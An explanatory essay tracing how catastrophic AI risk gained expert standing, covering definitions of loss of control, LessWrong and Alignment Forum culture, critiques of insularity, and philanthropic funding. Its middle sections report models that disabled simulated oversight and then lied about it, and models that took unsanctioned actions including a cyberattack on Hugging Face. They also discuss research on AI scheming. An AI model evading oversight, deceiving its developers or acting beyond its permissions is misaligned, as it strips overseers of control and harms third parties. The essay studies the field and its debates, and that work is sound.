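# How Catastrophic AI Risk Became a Mainstream Expert Concern: Communities, Funders, Venues and What Can Be Said

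## What the claim is and how its standing changed

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Mathematicians raised the idea almost as soon as there were computers, but for about sixty years very few people who built AI systems treated it as a practical matter. As of late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies, some winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) and a government-initiated scientific report discuss it as a serious possibility, though they disagree widely about how likely it is.

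### Three forms of the claim

The claim comes in three main forms, which people often treat as one. In the extinction form, humanity dies out. In the loss-of-control form, people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes, whether or not anyone dies. In the misuse form, a person or group uses AI to kill on a large scale, for instance by making and releasing a pathogen, and the AI does as its user asks.

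Catastrophic misuse requires less of the technology than other catastrophic AI risks do, and people can take it seriously without a view about what goals AI systems might have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, lists it under malicious use, alongside fraud and cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It is still hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would hinder a novice.

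Loss of control requires more, and its meaning is less settled. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the phrase for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same words. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions across laws and reports and found no agreement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility that people might recover control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes in its definition a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that covers many ordinary malfunctions.

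Stix and colleagues proposed a scale instead. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic impact as a stand-in for both, and marked off three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
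- Strict loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

On this scale, extinction is the most extreme form of loss of control rather than a separate claim. Stix and colleagues left out a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important, because they judged it too uncertain to plot. Many people who worry about AI have that future in mind, so two people who both fear "loss of control" may be picturing quite different events.

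The structure of the argument explains a good part of the disagreement among experts. For what it calls active loss of control, in which an AI system works against attempts to oversee it, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. All three have to hold. Someone who gives each condition an even chance, taking the others as given, arrives at one in eight. Someone who gives just one of them a chance of one in a thousand cannot get above one in a thousand, however freely they grant the rest. The sceptics in the report's survey of opinion hold positions of this kind: some expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Neither view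 rules out a terrorist with a helpful chatbot. (The report treats separately a passive kind of loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control withers.)

One can also accept that AI might cause a catastrophe but doubt that it would cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. He explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, that even launching all the world's 12,000-odd nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens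 might come close to killing everyone, and a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. But the AI would have to make extinction its objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that this would be very hard, though not impossible. The team deliberately set a high threshold, so even a catastrophe such as a nuclear war that killed billions would not have met it.

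Even specialists in preventing these outcomes disagree about them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field. Many named a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend) as the main threat, but there was more opposition to that view than the interviewer expected.

### A short chronology

- 1951: Alan Turing told a British audience that at some stage people should expect machines to take control.
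- 1965: The statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people need make if it stayed docile enough to control.
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case that machines far more capable than people could escape human control.
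- 2023: Leading AI researchers and company heads signed public statements, one of which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- September 2026: Days after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown and the leaders of rival companies agreed, as Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026).

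The central idea changed surprisingly little in those 75 years, and Turing's sentence would fit in a safety report today. What changed was who was willing to repeat it, and that changed at a very uneven pace. Good's article came 35 years before the founding of MIRI, while the statements of 2023 came only three years before the warnings of 2026. Eminence alone was evidently not enough to start a research programme, since Turing's and Good's remarks led to none.

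### Two theories of how expert ideas gain ground

Political scientists and sociologists have studied cases like this in other fields. The political scientist Peter Haas, in his *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share four things:

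- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- standards for judging what counts as knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices they direct at the problem in the belief that human welfare will gain.

Such communities gain influence when officials face a problem they cannot judge for themselves. Those officials want an explanation of how the problem works and what would follow from each choice, as well as raw data. Specialists provide the explanation, officials give them responsibility, and in time ministries and international secretariats adopt the specialists' outlook. One of Haas's cases is the ozone layer, where governments had to respond to a hypothesised threat to something invisible, miles above the ground. He also held that the distribution of power among states still limits what experts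 can achieve.

Shazeda Ahmed and Princeton colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. AI safety is the research field that aims to prevent serious harm from AI, often with catastrophic risk as its main concern. Ahmed's group studied the field's community through its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their definition is looser than Haas's and requires only shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

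The community is a mixed fit for Haas's own criteria. Its members clearly share values. Many came through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and through longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly in deciding what to do now. They also share standards, though these are partly the community's own, and much of the work appears on web forums or as preprints, without peer review. The 17 interviews suggest weaker agreement about causes. Members have the outline of a common policy enterprise, which is to reduce the danger before very capable systems arrive, but they disagree a lot about how to do it.

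Recognised expertise, which Haas takes for granted at the start, was what the community lacked for longest. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". The shared beliefs therefore came years before the standing, and a theory of how recognised experts influence governments explains less about how a group becomes recognised. Most research that followed Haas also looked only at groups of scientists, as Cross (2013) pointed out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, whereas philosophers, forum writers, grant-makers and company employees all contributed in this case.

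*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), by the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, covers the earlier stage, when a group pursues a research programme that others in its field resist. They modelled their account on studies of protest movements and proposed that such a group does better when high-status people share its complaint about the field, it can get resources such as money and jobs, it has places where members meet possible recruits, and it frames its ideas to suit the concerns of the people it wants to persuade.

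AI safety only partly meets Frickel and Gross's condition that high-status complainants help a movement to emerge. It emerged around Yudkowsky, who had no academic position. High-status complainants arrived later, first Bostrom at Oxford and then Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook and founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. AI safety meets the condition about resources better. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication it also funds. The movement also had places to recruit, including web forums such as LessWrong and, later, training programmes. Applications to one of these programmes rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

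The framing of AI risk changed with the audience. Machine-learning researchers had little interest in discussing human extinction, but an influential 2016 research agenda, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), presented the subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. Engineers could work on that problem without having a view on extinction.

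People in the movement knew this theory. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Frickel for the institute's website in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), which opens with Muehlhauser's summary of the four conditions. Frickel told him that ideas win when their champions organise support for them, and that the common belief in science as a contest of the best new ideas is largely mistaken. He gave the example of climate change, where deniers organised early and scientists had to organise in response, even though the evidence was on their side. We can therefore infer little about whether a claim is true from the fact that its supporters organised, since supporters of true ideas also need money and allies.

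*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on explanation in the social sciences, brings out a weakness in the theory. The theory lists conditions that favour a movement but doesn't show how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change. The conditions are also so broad that they will seem to fit almost any movement that has already succeeded. They are more useful for asking who lent their status to the claim, when they did so, and what had changed just before.

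### What "mainstream" can mean

Ahmed's group wrote that the community's ideas began entering the mainstream in 2022, referring to news coverage and to policymakers who turned to the community for answers. Krueger was talking about university departments. Both can be right, because "mainstream" covers at least three situations.

A subject may be mainstream in the sense that people can discuss it without harming their reputations. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared academics' older attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. This kind of acceptance can grow without anyone changing their estimate of the danger.

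Alternatively, many experts may hold the belief, but it is hard to say who the experts are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline determine whom the public and politicians treat as authorities. If AI safety means the study of catastrophic risks from future systems, its experts will mostly be people who already take those risks seriously. The two philosophers would prefer to define it as the study of all harms from AI, which would include researchers on bias, privacy and misinformation and might change the balance of opinion.

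Institutions may also act on the claim. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), Kevin Frazier saw a sign of the community's political influence in a US Senate working group's AI roadmap, which had a section on safeguarding against risks. The roadmap was not binding, so a law California enacted in 2025 is stronger evidence. It includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. The EU's code of practice likewise lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate.

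The three do not have to happen together or in any fixed order. Researchers may hold a belief but keep quiet because they expect to suffer for saying it. Governments may legislate against a danger while experts still argue over its definition, which is roughly what happened with loss of control.

### Three explanations

There are three main possible explanations for why the claim's standing changed. They could all be partly true, but each would leave different evidence.

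One explanation is that better AI made the claim credible. If so, opinion should move after visible jumps in capability, including among people with no ties to the movement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that in laboratory tests models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. But the report, whose evidence ends in late 2025, also judged that systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control, so the 2023 signatories must have been reacting to the speed of progress and where it seemed to lead. By September 2026 there was more direct evidence, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Models under internal test at Anthropic and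 OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face.

Another explanation is that organised funding and people spread the claim. If so, belief should follow grants, jobs and friendships, and be strongest among people inside that network. Ahmed's group attributes part of the claim's spread in 2022 to the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved that same year, but the concern kept spreading. This is evidence against explanations that rely on one donor, but weaker evidence against the influence of donors in general, because others kept funding the work.

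The last explanation is that companies gained commercially from the claim, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Transformer describes the tactic as "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the people who can be trusted to build the technology first. The companies have a lot of money at stake. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. But commercial interest cannot explain where the idea came from, since MIRI is older than OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (now part of Google). It is also hard to reconcile with how OpenAI reportedly treated its own researchers. A former employee told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than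 for claims about its downsides.

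## How online forums formed a research community outside universities

For about two decades, the community around MIRI had no departments, degrees or journals of its own to show who knew the subject. Its members met on online forums, which gradually developed ways to rank first ideas and later people.

### From mailing lists to the Alignment Forum

In the 1990s much of the discussion took place on Extropians, a mailing list about life extension, space settlement and other hoped-for technologies. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote for it. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky started a list called SL4, named after "shock level four", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. Neither list had a way to sort good arguments from bad, and few outsiders read them.

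Some people in these circles later became very influential. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now criticises it. Torres says the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a fairly extensive history in the movement before they started the company. Torres also thinks that without the movement's ideas, almost nobody would now be talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). This claim is hard to test because the companies' growth also depended on investors who, Torres says, expected to make billions.

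Two institutions supported the discussion. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, backed Yudkowsky while he wrote. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, studied the same questions within a university. In 2006, with FHI's support, Hanson and Yudkowsky began Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of human judgement. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for long stretches, on subjects from probability to why a powerful AI would not be kind by default.

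In 2009 those posts became the founding texts of LessWrong, a forum where anyone could write and readers voted on what they read. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping to shape their decision to join the field. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an essay on how the forum discusses AI risk, reports that over half of the site's members worked in computing and that 63.9 per cent favoured consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Consequentialists are probably easier to persuade to spend a career preventing one enormous future harm.

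The team behind LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective site for research. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The forums outlasted Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The university's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. By then the community had many other places to work.

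### How a forum makes an expert

Someone with no credentials could become a recognised alignment researcher in roughly five steps:

1. **A post.** The newcomer writes on LessWrong, where moderators read every first contribution by hand.
2. **Votes.** Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes of users with a higher score, or "karma", count for more, so the approval of established members is worth more from the outset.
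3. **Comments by known members.** Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so newcomers and professional researchers can argue in the same threads.
4. **Promotion and an invitation.** Members of the Alignment Forum can promote work from LessWrong to their own site. A writer whose work they promote regularly may get an offer of membership.
5. **A grant or a job.** People who hire or fund researchers already know the writer's name and work.

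The last step, from forum to job, has the least evidence. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than a random person from the internet. The forum's members also overlapped heavily with the employers, since in 2021 they were researchers at FHI, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and a few similar organisations, and their collaborators. It is therefore plausible that people found jobs through the forum, but this evidence doesn't show how many did.

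The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* describes how the forum admitted members. Membership was limited to about 50 to 100 people, who could post without review and promote the work of others. Working on alignment professionally, even doing great work, was not enough to qualify. Moderators were likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited to see a person's contributions.

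The rule left a lot to judgement. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator said he expected to judge a candidate's comments by asking, "would I reliably promote content like this?" He added that he found it hard to say what made a comment helpful or insightful. One user replied that he had just been approved and asked why.

Others failed to get in and were equally puzzled. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* was written by a researcher who had spent months summarising 70 interpretability papers with a co-author. The forum carried the summaries under his name, but he couldn't answer comments on them because he was not a member, and the moderators refused him membership after what he called a "long and opaque process". A moderator replied that members are more like curators than authors, and that most people whose posts appear on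 the forum are not members. From August 2021 non-members could submit work directly. Moderators promised to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence, and LessWrong published the piece while they decided.

Academic journal editors judge one paper at a time, and a published author has no say over the next submission. The AI Alignment Forum's moderators instead judged people, who became gatekeepers themselves once admitted. This keeps quality consistent with little work for moderators, because trusted members do the sorting as they read, but it also favours newcomers who resemble those members. One commenter on the forum's rules argued that researchers should be able to trust that everything on the site will interest them, even if the forum misses some good work.

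The forum's designers had asked 34 early users what they wanted to read. The users rated new theoretical research highest, at 4.4 out of 5, just above machine-learning research at 4.2. Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive scored only 2.2, the same as technical ideas unrelated to alignment. The members mostly wanted to proceed with the research, which suggests that many of them considered the case for it settled.

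### What Ahmed and her colleagues found

Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues published the fullest outside account of this community in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024. They asked how the community's social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain it. Ahmed had known of its members since her doctoral years at Berkeley, where they were a close-knit group on the margins of academic events. When Bankman-Fried's money arrived in 2022, she expected it to boost them.

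The group's way in was the money. As Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, they began with the FTX Future Fund to see who did AI safety work. From there they traced where the community's ideas came from and examined four sites of its practice:

- Web forums and career advice bring in people who are looking for a purpose and a like-minded group, and then direct them towards jobs.
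- Forecasting turns guesses about future AI into dates and probabilities.
- Safety research appears quickly, and other members build on it straight away.
- Prize competitions offer money for work on questions that the community considers important.

The study's main finding is that recruiting and research reinforce each other. It opens with a hypothetical student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads the forums' papers in the evening, a path the study calls very real. Because members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas keep reaching public debate even when outsiders criticise the community.

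Ahmed has since added that the people drawn in came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some from philosophy, and that they shared a small canon of books. She also told Hendrix that she often met people who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but really liked the community. This supports the second explanation for the claim's rise, that it spread through networks of people, because it suggests that some joined for the company and took up the ideas later or only in part.

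Because the study worked from a list of one donor's grants, it mainly covers the organised and well-funded part of the field and may miss people who worried about AI on their own. Ahmed's group also deliberately left out parallel communities such as AI ethics, which studies present harms like discrimination and surveillance. Without a comparison, we can't tell if AI safety is more self-reinforcing than other young fields. A study of this kind also can't show what experts would have believed if the forums had never existed.

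The special issue collected papers about power in AI that had struggled to get published. Its editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often discouraged the authors from naming power or criticising the computing community. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers, in what one editor called a "supportive peer review process". After meeting resistance from reviewers, these critics of the AI world did much as the alignment researchers had and arranged a venue among people who took their questions seriously.

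### Speed against outside criticism

The AI Alignment Forum says it prefers a website to a journal because authors can publish immediately, many readers rate the work, links make it easy to share, and newcomers can find everything in one place. It also describes its voting as a kind of peer review.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, defends the emphasis on speed. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and he compared that delay in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. Someone who expects AGI within two years may think a careful paper wastes much of the time left. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems. Reviewing is unpaid and tedious, and so many academics have used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, condemned the practice in its ethics rules.

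Researchers who want to share work quickly have good reason to publish before review, but less reason to skip review altogether. Most machine-learning researchers already post their papers as preprints and also submit them to conferences, so they get early readers and, some months later, critical reviews.

Krueger gives a less flattering account of why safety researchers didn't do the same. In March 2023, he urged them in a LessWrong post, "Publish or Perish", to make their work legible to academics. When he asked people outside universities why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last reason has much to do with speed, and the first suggests that the community was insular.

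Working outside universities meant the community received less outside criticism and lost some credibility. Krueger also wrote that certain confident claims on LessWrong, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", led established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the point at which people with the least knowledge are the most confident. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods because they did not engage with the venues where others had published them. Transformer writes that funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings, and that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends or partners in the same office or at an AI company.

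Many insiders agree with some of this. Excessive insularity was among the mistakes that came up most often in the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Several of the 17 people interviewed criticised MIRI, though none of them was from there. One interviewee, Holly Elmore, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. In *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, a commenter conceded that MIRI had been too secretive because it overestimated its ideas for making AI more capable. But he defended the field's jargon, arguing that people need the concept of "x-risk" and that no wording would make it sound less strange.

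Readers of Transformer made the stronger defence that the charge was out of date. One wrote that training programmes once recruited mainly among rationalists and effective altruists, but that most now looked for outsiders and one was advertising on LinkedIn. The same reader doubted that academia would prove less insular in a fair comparison. Another said that most participants in MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, publish at a main conference. This reader added that the UK's AI Security Institute had attracted traditional academics with a £15 million grant round, which had enough money for only half the projects the institute wanted to fund. Not all insiders disagreed with the article. One, who runs a safety programme, wrote that the community has a start-up mentality and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

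Some evidence on collaboration also suggests that the field is not a closed circle. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper for an August 2026 conference, maps collaborations in a selection of AI safety publications and finds that researchers with mixed credentials link universities to companies. The field therefore has more institutional variety than it had in LessWrong's early years. But people with different employers can still share the same friends, funders and premises, which is what the critics mainly objected to.

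### The ape-language comparison

In 2025 the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, applied the charge to research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee named Washoe, who had learned some sign language, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and admirers took this for a new compound word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace set out to confirm such findings with another chimpanzee, Nim. When his team reviewed the video recordings, they found that Nim was largely imitating or responding to signs his teachers had just made. After Terrace published this in 1979, much of the funding and enthusiasm for ape language research disappeared.

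Summerfield's group saw three similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. It thought researchers attributed human traits to systems too quickly, relied too much on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing for. The group also gave a social reason to expect such errors. In a passage that Transformer quotes, it observed that most of the papers came from a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" who had already argued that AGI could come soon, and that worried people may over-interpret behaviour that looks rogue. In Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel stressed that the group wants better evidence because it takes the risks seriously. The criticism came from a government body set up to study AI risk, so the field was not entirely closed to it.

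One reasonable reply is that some of these experiments aim only to show that a behaviour is possible, for which one genuine case is enough. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* lists such "existence proofs" among the field's standard techniques. But Washoe's swan was also meant to be one genuine case, so researchers still have to rule out more mundane explanations. They are much better placed to do this than Terrace, who had one chimpanzee and a limited stock of film. They can run the same model thousands of times, changing one detail of the instructions each time.

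Part of the comparison is also now out of date. The unsanctioned actions that came to light in September 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, had effects outside any experiment. Nobody has to interpret a model's intentions to establish that an attack took place. The warning about reading human motives into behaviour still applies to whether those models were scheming, because the word implies a concealed goal.

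### A proposed code of evidence

Better interpretation would not help much if nobody independent checks the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposed a code of eight principles in July. Ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, usually on average, but safety research has to show that a system will not do something terrible even when someone provokes it, which is much harder. The system may also behave well only because it is being tested. Navaie concludes that safety claims need stricter evidence than AI research usually requires.

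The demands increase with what depends on the claim:

- Authors of exploratory ideas label their conjectures, list their main uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest.
- Authors of findings meant to steer research plan the analysis in advance, report failures as well as successes, and release what others need to repeat the work.
- Anyone who claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures gets independent people to repeat or attack the result, and publishes a report of attempts to break it.
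- Anyone who uses a claim to justify deploying a system or making policy meets all eight principles, apart from documented exceptions.

Little would change for the writer of a speculative LessWrong post, who could still publish the same afternoon, but a company announcing that a new training method had made its model safer would have much more to do. Authors who wanted to withhold something because it was dangerous would need approval from a committee that included an outside expert. The committee members would sign a public record stating what kind of material they had withheld and when they would reconsider.

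Navaie's evidence that the code is needed is suggestive but limited. In a pilot with ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle, and all eight scored zero on structured accounting for uncertainty. Navaie also describes the scores for independent verification as "near zero" in every group of papers, but the averages in the table are between 0.75 and 1 for three of the four groups. A second person scored only three of the eight papers.

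The eight papers included the one behind InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, and several others that had passed review at leading conferences. So the forums cannot be the only cause of the lack of checking, and sending more work to conferences would not fix it by itself. Reviewers judge whether a paper is convincing by reading it, and very rarely repeat the experiment.

Navaie expects few companies to adopt the code voluntarily, because the first to do so would bear costs that its competitors avoid. Conferences could require compliance for acceptance, regulators could write parts of the code into existing rules, and funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. To discourage superficial compliance, important claims would be selected by lottery for an independent check. No one has yet tried the whole scheme, and Navaie presents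 it as a proposal to test.

Some alignment researchers also want a journal. *An Alignment Journal*, an announcement calling for authors, reviewers and editors, argues that peer review in the field is fragmented, and that there is too little of it because reviewers gain so little from doing it. A journal could fill gaps that the machine-learning conferences leave. Its effect on the field's insularity would depend on who reviewed for it. If the editors drew mainly on members of the Alignment Forum, authors would get closer scrutiny, but from people who already share their premises.

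## How donors paid for a field

Writing on a forum costs almost nothing, but people who wanted to study alignment full time needed salaries, and US science agencies had little interest in the subject. Private donors paid instead, and for most of the field's history only a few of them gave large amounts.

### From a donor to a researcher

In August 2023 four people decided to give $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that studies how neural networks change as they train. The money went through Manifund (2026), an online platform that gives budgets to "regrantors", who choose what to fund without asking a committee. Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste, enough time and a steady supply of promising projects. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, was a researcher at Anthropic. Another, Ryan Kidd, helped run MATS, a training programme whose alumni had co-founded Timaeus.

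Within three years Timaeus had merged with Resolution, an alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund uses this example to raise money, so it chose a success, and Coefficient might have funded Irving anyway. Still, the people who made the first funding decision were close to the people who benefited from it.

Most of the money goes through a more formal process. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of what Coefficient gives away. Its staff choose the grants, usually by looking for projects rather than taking applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that the person who investigates a typical grant now needs active approval from only one colleague. Twelve days after first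 talking to the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It relies on part-time recommenders and had twelve in 2026, two of them anonymous. About 40 other people can each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

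The funded organisations then select people. MATS looks for strong reasoning and research potential, and accepts applicants with no experience of machine learning. Its fellows work under mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and various non-profits. MATS (2026) counted 527 alumni by May 2026 and was moving to three cohorts a year. Applications to the programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes its admission rate as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Fellows now receive a stipend of $19,200, computing worth $24,000, and free housing and food.

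MATS reports that 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency or security. An earlier MATS announcement listed over 200 alumni at places including the three companies above, the UK's AI Security Institute and RAND. Many applicants presumably wanted such work already, so some would have found it without MATS. Comparing applicants who were narrowly admitted with those narrowly rejected would show how much difference the programme makes, but MATS has published no such comparison.

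Research institutes hire some of these people, often with money from the same donors. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, reports that Coefficient gave it $1.96 million in June 2022 and $22.7 million in October 2026, the latter being about a third of a three-year renewal worth $68 million. Coefficient's staff also encourage groups they like to ask for more money, including for higher salaries and more computing. They recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned.

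### The main donors up to 2024

Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015. FLI, a non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before, distributed much of it to university researchers through an open competition. The gift was larger than the whole field's spending in 2017, which was about $9 million. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665 million, though FLI's grants for 2025 came to only $7.08 million.

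Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was called until 2025, became the largest regular funder. Its published grants for AI safety totalled about $336 million over its first several years. The median grant was about $257,000, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in individuals and new projects. The small funders were not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022.

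SFF began in 2019. It distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. The total rose to $64 million in 2026, when Moskovitz became its second funder and put $29 million into the main round alongside Tallinn's $34 million.

The FTX Future Fund operated from February to November 2022. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety, a faster annual rate than Open Philanthropy's in 2023, when it spent about $46 million. The grants included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit that was building a research assistant; $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell; and $250,000 for a survey of when AI would exceed human performance. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Grantees lost future income and had to return many of the later grants, which gave them a reason to want several funders.

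### How much depends on one funder

Coefficient gave about 72 per cent of the roughly $566 million that eight funders provided in 2025, based on Manifund's figures. Coefficient gave $409 million, Longview Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors) $60 million, SFF $35 million, the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic $30 million, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund about $15 million, Schmidt Sciences $10 million, Manifund $6 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $1.2 million.

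This total leaves out governments and companies. The main government programme with a published total is the UK's Alignment Project, which awarded £27 million (about $36 million) in its first round. Company spending is much harder to estimate. The columnist Parmy Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people working on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and each costs $600,000 a year, about twice a typical salary, the companies spend $180 million a year. If their experiments need a lot of computing, the cost could easily be $2 million per person.

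| What the total includes | Total | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders | $566 million | 72% |
| Plus the UK's Alignment Project | $602 million | 68% |
| Plus 300 company staff at $600,000 each | $782 million | 52% |
| The same, with staff at $2 million each | $1,202 million | 34% |

These numbers are all approximate. Some grants appear twice because funders give to one another, and the UK money covers more than a year and includes company contributions. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. Without that fund, its share of philanthropic giving is 67 per cent, so including the fund does not change the result much. Assumptions about companies affect it far more.

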